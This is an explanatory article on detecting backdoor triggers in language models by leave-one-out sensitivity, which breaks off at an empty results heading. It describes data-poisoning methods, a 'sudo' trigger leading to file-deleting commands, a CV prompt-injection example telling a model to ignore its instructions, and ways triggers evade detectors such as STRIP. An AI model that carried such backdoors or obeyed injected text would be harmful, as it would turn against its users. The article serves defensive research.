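# Telling legitimate decisive words apart from malicious triggers by leave-one-out sensitivity

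## Decisive words, planted triggers and the leave-one-out test

Leave-one-out sensitivity measures how much a language model's answer depends on a single word of its prompt. A researcher deletes the word, runs the model again on the remaining text, and compares the two results. Researchers first used the measure to explain what models do, and later applied it to security. An attacker can make one odd word determine a model's whole answer, and deleting that word should change the answer noticeably. But deleting an ordinary word can change the answer just as much.

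Three short prompts show the problem:

1. "Do not delete the backups."
2. "Email the signed contract to Priya."
3. "sudo Write a function that sorts a list of names."

Removing "not" reverses the first instruction, and removing the name "Priya" from the second leaves the assistant with nobody to write to. Both are decisive words, meaning words in a benign prompt that the correct answer properly depends on.

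The third prompt is different because "sudo", a Unix command for running something with administrator's rights, adds nothing to a request for a sorting function. A normal model would mostly ignore it. But if somebody has tampered with the model's training so that it answers a prompt starting with "sudo" with a command that deletes files, then "sudo" is a trigger, a word or phrase that an attacker has set up to make a model produce the attacker's chosen output. This example is close to real experiments. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight tampered models that react to "sudo" at the front of the user's message. In one of their poisoned coding models, adding the word "Please" can make the model output a command that wipes a folder of sensitive data.

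### Tokens and output distributions

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the model's output distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. This is one reason researchers in this field nearly always work with logarithms.

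Wang and colleagues studied a slightly different kind of model, the masked diffusion language model. It starts with every position in the answer blank, predicts a distribution for every blank at once, and fills the blanks in over a number of steps. Each position still has an output distribution, so the leave-one-out idea still applies.

Neither process labels some tokens as commands and others as data. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls this the root of the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because a database can keep instructions and data apart, whereas in a language model there is only ever a "next token".

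### Who can plant what

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when its trigger is present. Planting one requires some control over training. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists four things an attacker might control: part of the training data, the model's parameters, the outside resources the model takes in while running, or the queries. Control of either of the first two is enough to plant a backdoor.

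Attackers need to control less training data than people had assumed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that each contained a snippet of normal prose, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Anthropic, which took part in the study, points out that anyone can publish text online that may end up in a training set. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.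 The study does offer some evidence about harmful behaviours. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the later fine-tuning stage instead, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

A backdoor is only useful to an attacker while nobody notices it. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested strings that resembled the trigger, and the poisoned models mostly behaved normally. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Some attacks use common triggers, such as "Please", but rarity is a reasonable default expectation.

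An attacker who tampers with a model also needs the trigger to reach a prompt. The attacker can type it in or, as Anthropic suggests, leave it on a website and wait for a model to retrieve the page. If the trigger is "sudo", a system administrator could also enter it by accident when asking about the command.

Prompt injection hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or email, to divert it from the user's task. The attacker needs no control over training. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate who controls only their CV hides a line in it telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. An injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) lists writing files, sending messages and leaking data among the actions an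 injection may cause.

An injected instruction works through its ordinary meaning, as a legitimate instruction does. A backdoor trigger like "sudo" instead relies on an association that someone trained into the model, so reading the prompt won't explain its effect.

### Leave-one-out influence, defined twice

The simpler definition fixes one response, usually the one the model has just given, and measures how much less likely it becomes when a word goes missing. Write R for the response:

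influence of word i = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without word i)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this form but removes sentences and paragraphs. Scoring every piece takes one run of the model on the full prompt and one more for each piece removed, so long prompts take a lot of compute. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) covers single tokens. It proves that if the joint effects of many tokens fade fast enough, a condition it calls stability, the number of runs needed to estimate every value to a given accuracy does not depend on the length of the prompt. It lists detecting poisoning attacks as a possible use. The idea is older than today's models. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) scored words by how much erasing them changed the log-likelihood of the correct label, rather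 than of the model's own answer.

The other definition needs no fixed response. It compares the whole output distribution before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P is the distribution with the word in place and Q the distribution without it, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible output y. Each logarithm in that sum is just the first definition applied to one output. The KL divergence is therefore the average log-probability drop, weighted by how likely the model was to give each output in the first place.

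To illustrate both, suppose a model can answer "Do not delete the backups" with only one of two words, with the invented probabilities below.

| Output | With "not" (P) | Without "not" (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| keep | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| delete | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The model answers "keep". The log-probability drop for that answer is log(0.9 / 0.2) = log 4.5, or about 1.50. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.8), which is 1.354 − 0.208, or about 1.15. Both use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. A drop of one nat divides the probability by e, about 2.72, so 1.50 nats corresponds to the 4.5-fold fall in the table.

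The log-probability drop can be negative. If the fixed response were "delete", the drop would be log(0.1 / 0.8), about −2.08, because removing "not" makes deletion more likely. KL divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction.

Real responses have many tokens, so a leave-one-out test has to combine the changes across tokens into one score. Kim and colleagues divide the log-probability drop by the length of the output. Wang and colleagues compute a KL divergence at each output position and average the five largest, because an influential word may affect only a few positions. The choice matters for a prompt like the second one. "Priya" may determine one or two tokens of a long email and leave the rest nearly unchanged, so an average over the whole email would make the name look unimportant. Researchers also differ on whether to delete, mask or replace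 a word, which can affect the result too.

Neither number shows whether the model ought to depend on the word. A word is decisive if the correct answer depends on it and influential if a particular model's answer does, so it can be one without being the other. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of questions that differed only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. These questions are slightly strange, and models may well do better with an order not to delete something.

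Getting the same answer with and without "not" also doesn't show that the word had no influence, since probabilities can shift a good deal without changing the most likely answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models that get negation wrong still contain components that process it correctly, but that attention in the late layers promotes a shortcut over them. The size of the effect of "not" therefore has to be measured case by case. Detection is hard when the model is competent, because "not" then has the large influence it should have.

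### From a score to an alarm

A detector has to turn these numbers into a yes or a no. Typically it scores every word, takes the highest score as the prompt's score, and raises an alarm if that exceeds a threshold. The threshold usually comes from prompts known to be clean, so setting it requires no examples of attacks. Wang and colleagues, for instance, aim to flag 5% of clean prompts, so they score 50 of them and set the threshold at the third-highest score.

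Two rates describe how well the detector works. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of triggered prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, for which 5% is a common target. That target may not hold on new prompts. When Wang and colleagues calibrated their detector for 5% on unpoisoned models, it flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of clean prompts outside the calibration set. Even at 5%, a service that receives 100,000 benign prompts a day would block 5,000 of them.

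To judge a score without committing to a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for all possible thresholds and report the area under that curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random triggered prompt scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most triggered prompts when few false positives are allowed. One of Wang and colleagues' simpler baselines, which scores prompts by the probability the model assigns to their words, reached an AUROC of 0.896 on one group of attacks but caught only 39% of the triggered prompts at a 5% false-positive rate.

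### What else could tell them apart

Suppose a detector runs on the three prompts, and the model handles negation and names correctly. "not", "Priya" and "sudo" all get high scores. Relabeling the outputs in the table above as "malicious command" and "sorting code", and replacing "not" with "sudo", leaves the KL divergence at 1.15 nats. A trigger stands out from the rest of its prompt, but so do decisive words, so this doesn't help much in telling them apart. Liu and colleagues use a statistical outlier test to find the passages that matter in ordinary question answering, and they cite earlier work which found that only a few passages usually have much effect on the response. If all three prompts contain one word with high influence, what, if anything, separates the third from the other two?

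There are four broad answers. The first is that influence alone is enough, because an active trigger shifts the output unusually far compared with the surrounding words. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *UniGuardian* to build a single detector for backdoors, prompt injection and adversarial text, though they acknowledge that masking a task-critical word in a clean prompt can also change the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that influence needs a second signal, and they look for words that are both influential and poorly supported by their context, such as "sudo" in a request for a sorting function. Kim and colleagues rely on the origin of the text, treating an influential passage as suspect when it comes from a web page or a tool's output and outweighs the user's own request. The most sceptical answer is that sensitivity cannot distinguish triggers from legitimate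 words without outside assumptions, because whether a word should have changed the answer depends on what the user wanted and who shaped the model, neither of which can be determined from a change in output probabilities.

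## What robust statistics says about the influence of one word

Robust statistics develops methods whose results stay roughly right when some of the data are bad. Its founders needed to measure how far a single observation can move an estimate, and their measures closely resemble leave-one-out influence. They also had to decide what to do with highly influential observations, and the same decision arises in trigger detection.

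### The influence curve

Let F be the distribution that the data come from, and let T be a statistic such as the mean or the median, so that T(F) is its value for that distribution. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studies what is essentially the first derivative of T. Suppose that a small fraction ε of the data takes the single value x instead of coming from F. If δₓ is the distribution that always yields x, then the contaminated distribution is (1 − ε)F + εδₓ, and the influence curve is

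IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

If F has mean μ, the contaminated distribution has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε gives the influence of x on the mean, which is x − μ. A value ten times as far from the mean has ten times the influence, and this influence has no upper bound. Contamination above the median, however, raises the median by the same small amount whether x is just above it or a million units away.

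The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence curve. It is infinite for the mean and about 1.25 for the median of a standard normal distribution.

In a real sample ε can't shrink to zero, because each observation carries a weight of 1/n. John Tukey's sensitivity curve deals with this by adding one value x to a sample of n − 1 values and computing

SC(x) = n[Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁]

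where Tₙ₋₁ is the statistic before the addition and Tₙ the statistic after it. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, describes it as a finite-sample version of Hampel's curve. It spread largely as folklore, since Tukey put it in a mimeographed draft of his textbook and left it out of the printed one.

Take the sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, whose mean and median are both 4, and add the value 104. The mean rises to 124/6, or about 20.67, so its sensitivity curve value is 6 × (124/6 − 4) = 100. The median rises to 4.5, so its value is 6 × (4.5 − 4) = 3. Adding 1,004 instead of 104 raises the mean's value to 1,000 but leaves the median's at 3.

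Deleting 104 from the six numbers compares the same two samples, so a leave-one-out test would give the same figures. Tukey's jackknife also works by deletion, and computes the contribution of the omitted observation as nTₙ − (n − 1)Tₙ₋₁. In this example, the contribution is 104 for the mean, which is the observation itself, and 7 for the median. More generally, Víšek's *Sensitivity Analysis of M-Estimates* derives a bound on how much the coefficients can change when one observation is deleted, for a large family of regression methods. The bound is proportional to the gross-error sensitivity.

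*A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) defines the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of a sample that someone must replace to move a statistic arbitrarily far. For the mean, replacing one observation is enough. The median of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 stays within the original range after two replacements but can go anywhere after three. In large samples, the median's breakdown point approaches one half, which is the highest possible because the clean data have to be in the majority.

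### Words as observations

We can apply these ideas to prompts by treating the words as the observations, the model as the statistic, and the output distribution as the statistic's value. The value can be a whole distribution, since Marusic and colleagues define influence functions and breakdown points for Bayesian posteriors, which are also distributions. But treating words as observations is an analogy, and it fails in several places.

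One difference between a prompt and a statistical sample is that the order of words matters. Marusic and colleagues treat a statistic as a function of the empirical distribution, which records how often each value occurs but not the order of the values. The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 have the same mean in any order, but "Priya owes Tom money" and "Tom owes Priya money" describe different debts. So a word has no influence curve of its own, because its influence depends on its position and on every other word in the prompt.

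A prompt also isn't a random sample of words from a population that the user wants to estimate something about. Huber recounts that Tukey came to prefer the term "resistance" to "robustness". Resistance means that small changes to the actual sample have little effect on the estimate, while robustness refers to an underlying population. A leave-one-out test measures resistance in this sense, for one model's answer to one prompt.

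Deleting a word isn't an infinitesimal change either, because the whole word is removed at once. For the mean this makes no difference, because the effect of contamination is exactly proportional to its weight, but a language model's output need not change in proportion. Researchers can slightly shrink the vector that represents a word inside the model and measure how fast the output changes, but that rate may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting the word. The factor n also loses its justification. It compensates for each observation's weight of 1/n, but "not" carries far more than a fifth of the meaning of the five-word sentence "Do not delete the backups".

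The classical breakdown point also needs adjusting, because a probability can't go to infinity. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) instead ask what fraction of the observations must change to move a statistic by a chosen amount. In the invented example of the backups, deleting "not" lowered the probability of "keep" from 0.9 to 0.2. If deletion counts as a change and the chosen amount is 0.5, the threshold breakdown point of that prompt is one word in five. Ke and Avella Medina also apply the idea to hypothesis tests, asking how many observations would have to change to reverse a test's result. A statistician would worry if one observation could do that, but someone who had written "not" would want the answer to change without it.

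A good estimator of location should bound the influence of every point because all the observations measure the same quantity, so when one disagrees wildly with the rest, the rest are probably right. The words of a prompt don't measure the same quantity, and this is the most serious failure of the analogy. In "Do not delete the backups", every word except "not" is compatible with deleting the backups, so a model that followed the majority, as the median does, would delete them. A good instruction follower must let some single words overturn everything else, while an attacker's "sudo" should have almost no effect on a request for a sorting function. A uniform bound on influence would limit the legitimate words along with the trigger.

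Statisticians don't regard all influence as harmful either. In regression, an observation has high leverage if its explanatory variables lie far from those of the other observations, so it can pull strongly on the fitted line. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, distinguish good leverage points, which lie near the line suggested by the other data and make the fit more accurate, from bad ones, which lie far from it. In their example, 47 stars from one cluster are plotted by surface temperature and brightness. Most of the stars follow an upward slope, but four giants pull the least-squares line so hard that it slopes downward. The giants are bad leverage points, but their measurements are correct, and they belong to a different population.

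Telling good leverage points from bad ones requires measuring both how far out a point lies and how well it agrees with the rest of the data. A leave-one-out score measures only the size of a word's effect. In regression, the other data indicate what the effect should have been, but the other words in a prompt often don't. For example, nothing in "Email the signed contract to" makes Priya a more likely recipient than anyone else.

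Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, borrow a distinction between a discordant observation, which looks surprising to the investigator, and a contaminant, which comes from the wrong source. In one of their examples, a wrongly set instrument produced four of 20 measurements. One of these, 17.64, stands out among values between 7.36 and 7.92, while the other three look normal. A planted trigger is a contaminant, but influence scores can only find discordant words, which include legitimate ones such as "not".

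### Scoring a word against the rest of its prompt

Raw influence scores vary with the prompt, the response and the model, so a detector might instead measure how unusual a word's score is within its own prompt. UniGuardian, for example, standardises its scores this way. The usual measure is the z-score, which subtracts the mean of the scores and divides by their standard deviation. It can behave unexpectedly when there are few scores.

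Suppose a detector creates ten variants of a prompt, each with a different word masked. One variant shifts the output by an amount s and the other nine don't shift it at all. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The mean shift is s/10.
- The mean of the squared shifts is s²/10, so the variance is s²/10 − s²/100 = 0.09s².
- The population standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.3s.
- The z-score of the influential variant is (s − 0.1s) / 0.3s = 3.

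When the other words in a prompt have no effect on the output, the size of one word's shift cancels out of its z-score. A "sudo" that shifts the output by ten nats and a "Priya" that shifts it by half a nat then both get a z-score of 3. The z-score therefore measures how isolated a word's influence is, but not how strong it is.

The largest possible z-score among n scores is √(n − 1) with the population standard deviation, or 3 for ten scores. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, the maximum is (n − 1)/√n, a result that Iglewicz and Hoaglin credit to Shiffler. This is 1.79 for five scores, 2.85 for ten and 4.25 for 20. A detector that flags z-scores above 3 therefore can't flag any of ten variants with either standard deviation. Because the maximum rises with the number of variants, a threshold that is easy to reach in a long prompt can be impossible to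 reach in a short one.

Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example of five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3, one of which is mistakenly recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The false value has a z-score of only 1.79, the highest possible for five numbers. The largest z-score in the correct data was 1.41, so a tenfold error barely raises the largest z-score. This happens because the outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, and both are used to compute its z-score.

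Several outliers can hide one another even more effectively. If k of n variants shift the output by the same amount and the rest don't shift it, each influential variant has a z-score of √((n − k)/k). For ten variants this gives:

| Influential variants | z-score of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 1.00 |

Statisticians call this effect masking, a term unrelated to masking a word. An attacker could benefit from it without doing anything clever. If a request already contains a "not" and a name, and each has about as much influence as "sudo", the score for "sudo" falls from 3 to 1.53. Distorted estimates can also make ordinary observations look like outliers, which statisticians call swamping.

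The standard remedy, often called the Hampel identifier, replaces both ingredients of the z-score. The median takes the place of the mean. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, takes the place of the standard deviation, and is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

robust score = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data are normal. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two outliers, 8.2 and 8.3. The outliers' ordinary z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91. The median is 2.45 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.15, so their robust scores are 25.86 and 26.31, far above the recommended cutoff of 3.5. For the false length in Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, the ordinary score is 1.79 and the robust score is 1,277.5.

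For prompts, this rule preserves the size of a shift and withstands masking as long as the influential words are a minority. But in the example with nine inert variants, those variants all score zero, so the median and the MAD are both zero and the formula divides by zero. A detector therefore needs a minimum value for the MAD, and that value largely decides the outcome. A shift of 1.15 nats gets a robust score of about 7.8 if the minimum is 0.1 nats, and about 0.8 if it is 1 nat. In practice, removing almost any word changes the probabilities slightly, so the MAD is more likely to be tiny than exactly zero. But a tiny MAD gives a very large score to any word that matters at all, including every decisive word in an otherwise unremarkable prompt.

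The cutoff of 3.5 is also questionable for words. Iglewicz and Hoaglin chose it using simulated normal data, and they warn that points from a different distribution may look like outliers when they are not. KL scores probably have a long right tail, since a few words often account for most of the total. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that the ordinary boxplot, another common outlier rule, typically flags many regular points when the data are asymmetric. Setting the threshold from clean prompts, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids assuming normality.

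A prompt's highest word score tends to rise with the number of words, so a threshold calibrated on short clean prompts is likely to flag too many long ones. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give figures for normal data. A single observation has a probability of 0.00135 of being at least 3 standard deviations above the mean. The probability that the largest observation is that high is 0.053 in a sample of 40 and 0.126 in a sample of 100. Word scores are neither normal nor independent, so these figures don't carry over exactly.

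### Influence functions over training data

Machine-learning researchers usually mean something else by an influence function. They want to know which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour, so the thing they imagine removing is a training example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace this use from Hampel to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. The ideal experiment would remove one example, retrain the model without it, and compare the predictions. A separate retraining for every example is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate the result:

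influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the text whose prediction is in question, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which z pulls the model's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into an estimated shift of the parameters. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(z′) estimates how much it would change the loss on z′.

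This is much closer to Hampel's original than a leave-one-out test on a prompt is. The trained parameters are an estimate computed from many observations, the training loss averages over examples regardless of their order, and the formula describes an infinitesimal change in one example's weight. However, the method assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of it by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checking whether each version could find those sentences. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. A leave-one-out test on a prompt needs no approximation, because the parameters stay fixed and running the model again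 gives the exact change in its output.

In a backdoored model, influence over training data might reveal which documents created the backdoor, and influence within a prompt might reveal which word triggered it. Both methods can miss a cause that has duplicates. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that removing one training example at a time can overlook the effect of a group. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with 250 similar documents, and removing one would probably leave it intact, so each document could have almost no measured influence. Removing one word at a time from a prompt can miss redundant words for the same reason.

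Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, apply the training-data version to prompts. Their detector, CodeSIFT, looks for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. For each prompt, it estimates how far the model's parameters would move if the code generated for that prompt received extra weight in training. A statistical test then compares a batch of incoming prompts with a benign reference set. On models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, CodeSIFT reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 when a moderate to high share of the batch was malicious. That result is for whole batches, and the score does not identify which word in which prompt was responsible.

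## The view that a trigger shows itself by the size of its influence

The case for relying on influence alone starts from what an attacker needs. A backdoor that works on some prompts and fails on others is of limited use, so the attacker trains the model to give the chosen output whenever the trigger appears, whatever else the prompt contains. Lin and colleagues express this goal as a minimisation. The attacker wants to make

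Σ L( f(x ⊕ t, θ), yᵗ )

as small as possible, where x is an ordinary prompt, x ⊕ t is the same prompt with the trigger t inserted, f is the response of a model with parameters θ, L is the loss, and yᵗ is the attacker's chosen output. The sum runs over many different prompts. Since yᵗ stays the same while x keeps changing, the model does best by letting t determine the output and ignoring x.

On this view, removing the trigger should change the output completely, because the model goes back to answering x. The output should barely change if any other word is removed, because the model was already ignoring those words. In an ordinary prompt, many words contribute to the answer, so no single one should stand out as much. The attacker can't easily avoid detection by weakening the trigger, since a weaker trigger would fail more often.

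The claim about ordinary prompts is the weak point. A trigger needs a large influence to achieve the attacker's goal, but that goal doesn't limit the influence of ordinary words like "not" or "Priya". Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether triggers stand out.

### Earlier detectors built on the idea

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) relied on the second prediction to detect triggers in images. In their main example, a tampered classifier of handwritten digits reads any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. The detector blends each incoming image with 100 other digits, one at a time, and measures how uncertain the classifier is about each blend. The classifier gives varied and uncertain predictions for a clean 8, but still confidently reads an 8 with the square as a 7. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector missed no triggered images in four of the five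 combinations of trigger and dataset, and 1.85% in the fifth. For text, they suggest replacing random words instead, since the trigger will usually survive.

An attacker can avoid this test with a trigger that works reliably only on the inputs they care about. Gao and colleagues built a trigger that made a classifier mistake aeroplanes, cats and five other classes for horses 98.2% of the time, but had this effect on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The trigger's effect then depends on the rest of the image, and they conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples.

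The assumption is even weaker for image generators. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, call it "Trigger Dominance" and note that a backdoor may replace only one object or patch, while the prompt still determines the rest of the picture. Changing the other words then changes the picture whether or not a trigger is present. Their detector, NaviT2I, still looks for unusually influential words, but it measures influence inside the network. It masks each word in turn, skipping very common ones, and records how much the neurons' activations change in the first step of generation. It divides this by the change in the text's embedding, the vector that represents the text's meaning, and compares the largest result with the average of the lower ones.

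NaviT2I averaged an AUROC of 0.963 across eight attacks, with a low of 0.855 for an attack triggered by "beautiful cat". Its alarm threshold is the mean score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If those scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed the threshold.

*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) applied leave-one-out influence to text. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. Chen and Dai score a word by adding two numbers: how much the hidden state changes when the network reads the word, and how much the final hidden state changes when they delete it. When the trigger was "time flies like an arrow", "flies" and "arrow" scored highly, while the other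 three words had ordinary scores.

Chen and Dai also found words outside the trigger with even higher average scores, so they did not rely on influence alone. They took the five highest-scoring words from every training text and ranked them by

average score × log₁₀ N × log₁₀(s / N)

where N is the number of texts with the same label in which the word made the top five, and s is a constant. A word that was influential in only one text gets zero, because log 1 is zero. A planted trigger has to appear in many training texts, so it survives this filter. Across 24 poisoned datasets, removing the texts that contained the top-ranked word eliminated at least 91% of the poisoned samples, and more than 90% of the removed texts were poisoned. The ranking always has a winner, however, so on a clean dataset it selects an ordinary word. A detector that has to judge a single prompt has no such counts to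 help it.

In *IMBERT*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied text classifiers using gradients instead of deletion. Gradients measure how fast the loss changes when a word's vector changes slightly. They assumed that "the triggers dominate the final predictions". The words with the largest gradients were triggers 94% to 98.5% of the time when the triggers were inserted nonsense words, but only 60% to 76% of the time when the trigger was a sentence.

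He and colleagues then tried deleting the three most influential tokens from every film review. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 36.7%, but accuracy on clean reviews also fell by 16.6 percentage points, to 75.8%. In "a sometimes tedious film", for example, the most influential word is "tedious", and without it the classifier can't identify the review as negative. A revised version of the defence protected the decisive words and reduced accuracy by only one point, but it let more triggers through, and the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time.

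In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) use gradients to repair a language model after a user reports an unsafe response. They measure how sensitive the probability of that response is to each prompt token, split the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, and treat the high-scoring cluster as the trigger. They expect triggers to score far higher because attackers optimise them to control the output. Across five attacks and four datasets, the method found roughly 90% to 98% of the trigger tokens, and 9% to 19% of the tokens it selected were benign.

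Those errors do little harm in a repair, because the retraining also keeps the model close to its old behaviour on benign prompts. They would matter more in a detector, because splitting the tokens into two clusters produces a high-scoring cluster for nearly any prompt, even one with no trigger. The method can therefore suggest which words led to a bad response, but not whether an attacker planted them. For example, its usual test trigger, "Current year: 2026", would also be decisive in a question about somebody's age.

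### How UniGuardian scores a prompt

UniGuardian, the detector by Lin and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to use influence alone with large language models. It needs no examples of attacks and no training of its own. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the full prompt as usual. Suppose the answer has k tokens.
2. The detector makes n copies of the prompt and replaces m randomly chosen words in each with a mask token. For a prompt of L words, n is 2L and m is about L^0.3, so a prompt of 118 words gets 236 copies with about four masked words each.
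3. The model processes every copy followed by the original answer, and the detector records the logits at each position of the answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.
4. For each copy i, the detector computes Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(L_bⱼ))². Here Lᵢⱼ stands for the logits at position j with the masked prompt, L_bⱼ for those with the full prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
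5. The detector converts the n values of Sᵢ into z-scores. The highest of them is the prompt's suspicion score.

Every copy contains the model's own answer, so detection doesn't require knowing what the attacker wanted. Lin and colleagues mask several words at once because some words matter only in combination. In a 118-word prompt, any given word has a 99.97% chance of being masked in at least one copy. However, a high-scoring copy has about four masked words, any of which could be responsible for the score.

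Sᵢ also differs from the two definitions of leave-one-out influence given earlier. Adding 2 to every logit changes Sᵢ but not the output distribution. Raising a logit from 10 to 20 barely changes Sᵢ, because the sigmoid is already close to 1 at 10.

Lin and colleagues report suspicion scores above 4,000 for some backdoored prompts. An ordinary z-score over n copies can't exceed √(n − 1), so a score of 4,000 would require about 16 million copies. They presumably standardise in some other way.

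The single-forward strategy saves time by scoring the prompt's hundreds of copies while the model answers, rather than afterwards. It processes the original prompt and all its copies as rows of one batch. At each step, the model computes logits for the next token in every row, the detector updates its scores, and the software appends the token chosen for the original prompt to every row. The suspicion score is therefore ready at the same time as the answer. On a model with 32 billion parameters, this cut the time for a prompt-injection example from 18.4 to 7.3 seconds. The model still has to process every copy, so the strategy reduces waiting time but not necessarily computation.

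### What the supporting proposition assumes

Lin and colleagues support the method with a proposition about triggered prompts. It compares two masks of the same size, one that covers at least part of the trigger and one that misses it. Under certain conditions, the first mask raises the loss on the attacker's output by at least γ more than the second does, where γ is a positive number.

One condition is smoothness, meaning that a constant H limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the logits move. The other, directional sensitivity, is

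⟨∇F, Δₜ − Δₓ⟩ ≥ γ + (H/2)(‖Δₜ‖² + ‖Δₓ‖²)

F is the loss as a function of the logits, and ∇F is its gradient for the unmasked prompt. Δₜ is the change in the logits from masking the trigger, and Δₓ is the change from masking other words. The left side is a linear estimate of how much more the loss rises when the mask covers the trigger than when it covers other words. The term with H is the largest error that curvature can cause in this estimate. The condition requires the estimated gap to exceed γ even after allowing for this error, which guarantees that the true gap is at least γ.

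The condition already contains most of the conclusion. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume directional sensitivity separately, because optimising an attack does not by itself guarantee it.

The condition can also fail for the strongest triggers. Suppose the answer is one token with two possible values, and the trigger gives the attacker's token a probability of 0.99. Masking the trigger lowers this probability to 0.01, which raises the loss on that token by about 4.6 nats, a very large gap. Masking other words changes nothing. But the loss is almost flat where the probability is close to 1, so the straight-line estimate is only about 0.09, while the error term is about 10.6. The conclusion is true in this example, but the proposition can't establish it.

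A more basic limitation is that the proposition compares words within one triggered prompt, whereas a detector has to compare triggered prompts with clean ones. The proof doesn't depend on the trigger being malicious, so every step still holds if "not" replaces the trigger and "keep" replaces the attacker's output.

For clean prompts, Lin and colleagues offer only an intuition that two small masks should have similar effects on the loss if both preserve the information the task needs. A mask over "not" in "Do not delete the backups" clearly removes such information, and they concede that masking task-critical words does so in general. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that target models' reasoning, is less cautious and describes UniGuardian as based on the idea that clean prompts remain stable when parts are removed. This can't be true of all clean prompts, because some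 contain decisive words.

### How well it worked

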